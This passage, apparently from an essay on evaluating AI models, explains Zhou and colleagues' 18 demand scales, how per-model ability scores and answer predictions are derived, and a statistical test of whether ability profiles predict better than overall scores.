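They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. The levels are supposed to reflect how rare a capable person is. At level 2, a group of 100 people should have a 95% chance of including someone who can answer the question. At level 3, the same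 chance requires a group of 1,000.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, by following written descriptions of the levels. Nobody counted how many people could answer each question. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 0.7 is usually considered good.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the demand on each scale. For a given level on a scale, they used only questions with no higher demand on any other scale, so that a failure was more likely to be due to the ability being measured. They fitted a falling curve to the success rates. The model's ability on that scale is essentially the demand level where the curve crosses 50%.

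For example, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the selected natural-science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3 on that scale. If the test contained many more copies of the level 5 questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same. Unlike a factor score, this ability doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

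Ability scores above 5 are less certain because the questions have no separate levels beyond 5. Zhou and colleagues therefore assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the weight when fitting the curve. The strongest models in the study, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old. Current models would need harder questions, for which the researchers propose a further scale from 5 to 10.

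The scales correspond only partly to the running example. One covers spatial reasoning, and another, "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", is close to the conceptual level. None is specific to attributes or order. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at questions on which a given demand was the highest or tied for highest, success fell as that demand rose on all 18 scales except spatial reasoning. They attribute the exception to how few questions made any spatial demand. This is plausible, but it means these data give a buyer little reason to trust a model's spatial ability score.

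### Predicting individual answers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical program that combines many decision trees, on the demand ratings and the model's results. They then tested it on questions left out of training. Some came from the same tasks as the training questions, some from tasks left out entirely, and some from benchmarks left out entirely.

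The measure, called AUROC, is the chance that the program rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. A model's average accuracy also gives 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of success. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Basis for the prediction | Same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
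| All the demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One general difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average accuracy alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy, even on unfamiliar tasks. This is probably a misreading of the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and comes from familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and only 0.71 for o1.

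Comparing the full set of ratings with a single difficulty rating is most informative, because anyone could get that rating by asking GPT-4o how hard a question is on a scale from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, the single rating gives about four-fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing. The full set adds a real but modest amount, and some of that has nothing to do with abilities. A program given only how unusual, long and guessable each question was reached 0.64 on new benchmarks. Six of the 19 ratings were enough to reach 0.74, so a profile with 18 abilities may be much longer than prediction requires.

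These results also test the ratings of the questions, not the ability profiles of the models, because the random forest learns directly from a model's past results and doesn't use its profile. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that does use the profiles. It subtracts each demand from the model's ability on that scale, converts the difference into a chance of success, and combines the chances with the same family of averages that Fourati uses. The best of three exponents, 0.25, gave an AUROC of 0.76 over the whole set of questions.

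The formula is better at ranking questions than at giving the chance of success. In the earlier example of a system that should fail (abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 against demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0), the four separate chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their geometric mean is 52%, so the formula gives roughly even odds to a system that should almost certainly fail. Multiplying the chances would give 7%, which fits the explanation much better. With the exponent of 0.25, the formula's predicted chances were wrong by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point for the random forest on familiar tasks.

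### The test a profile must pass

A profile is worth reporting if it predicts new results better than the overall score alone. This standard is hard to meet because the overall score is based on more questions and so has less random error.

The difference can be worked out for a profile like Model C's. With 50 questions per level and success rates near 60%, a level score has a sampling variance of 0.24 / 50 = 0.0048. The overall score is based on 200 questions, so its sampling variance is only 0.0012. But an overall score also misses any real difference between a model's ability at one level and its general ability. If *d* is the typical size of that difference, the average squared errors in predicting the model's true success rate at a level are

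error from the level score = 0.0048

error from the overall score = 0.0012 + *d*²

The two are equal when *d*² = 0.0036, or *d* = 0.06. If models typically differ from their own average by less than 6 percentage points, the overall score predicts their spatial results better than their spatial score does. With only ten questions per level, the threshold rises to about 13 points.

An evaluator can predict better by combining the two scores than by using either one alone. When *d* is exactly 6 points, the best prediction is halfway between them. Model C scored 60% on spatial questions and 71% overall, so the evaluator should expect about 65.5% on new spatial questions. With more questions, or larger real differences among the levels, the prediction should move closer to the spatial score.

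To find out which case applies, the evaluator needs results from many models on new spatial tasks, preferably in a different format from the original test. Before anyone sees those results, the evaluator should predict each model's new score twice, once from the overall score alone and once from the overall and spatial scores together, and record both predictions. The evaluator then compares the average errors of the two methods. If adding the spatial score doesn't reduce the error, that score may still describe how the model did on those 50 questions, but a buyer has no reason to use it for anything else.

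The same check works for demand scales. The evaluator can replace a model's 18 abilities with their average, keep each question's demands unchanged, and see whether the predictions get worse. This separates the profile's contribution from that of knowing which questions are hard.
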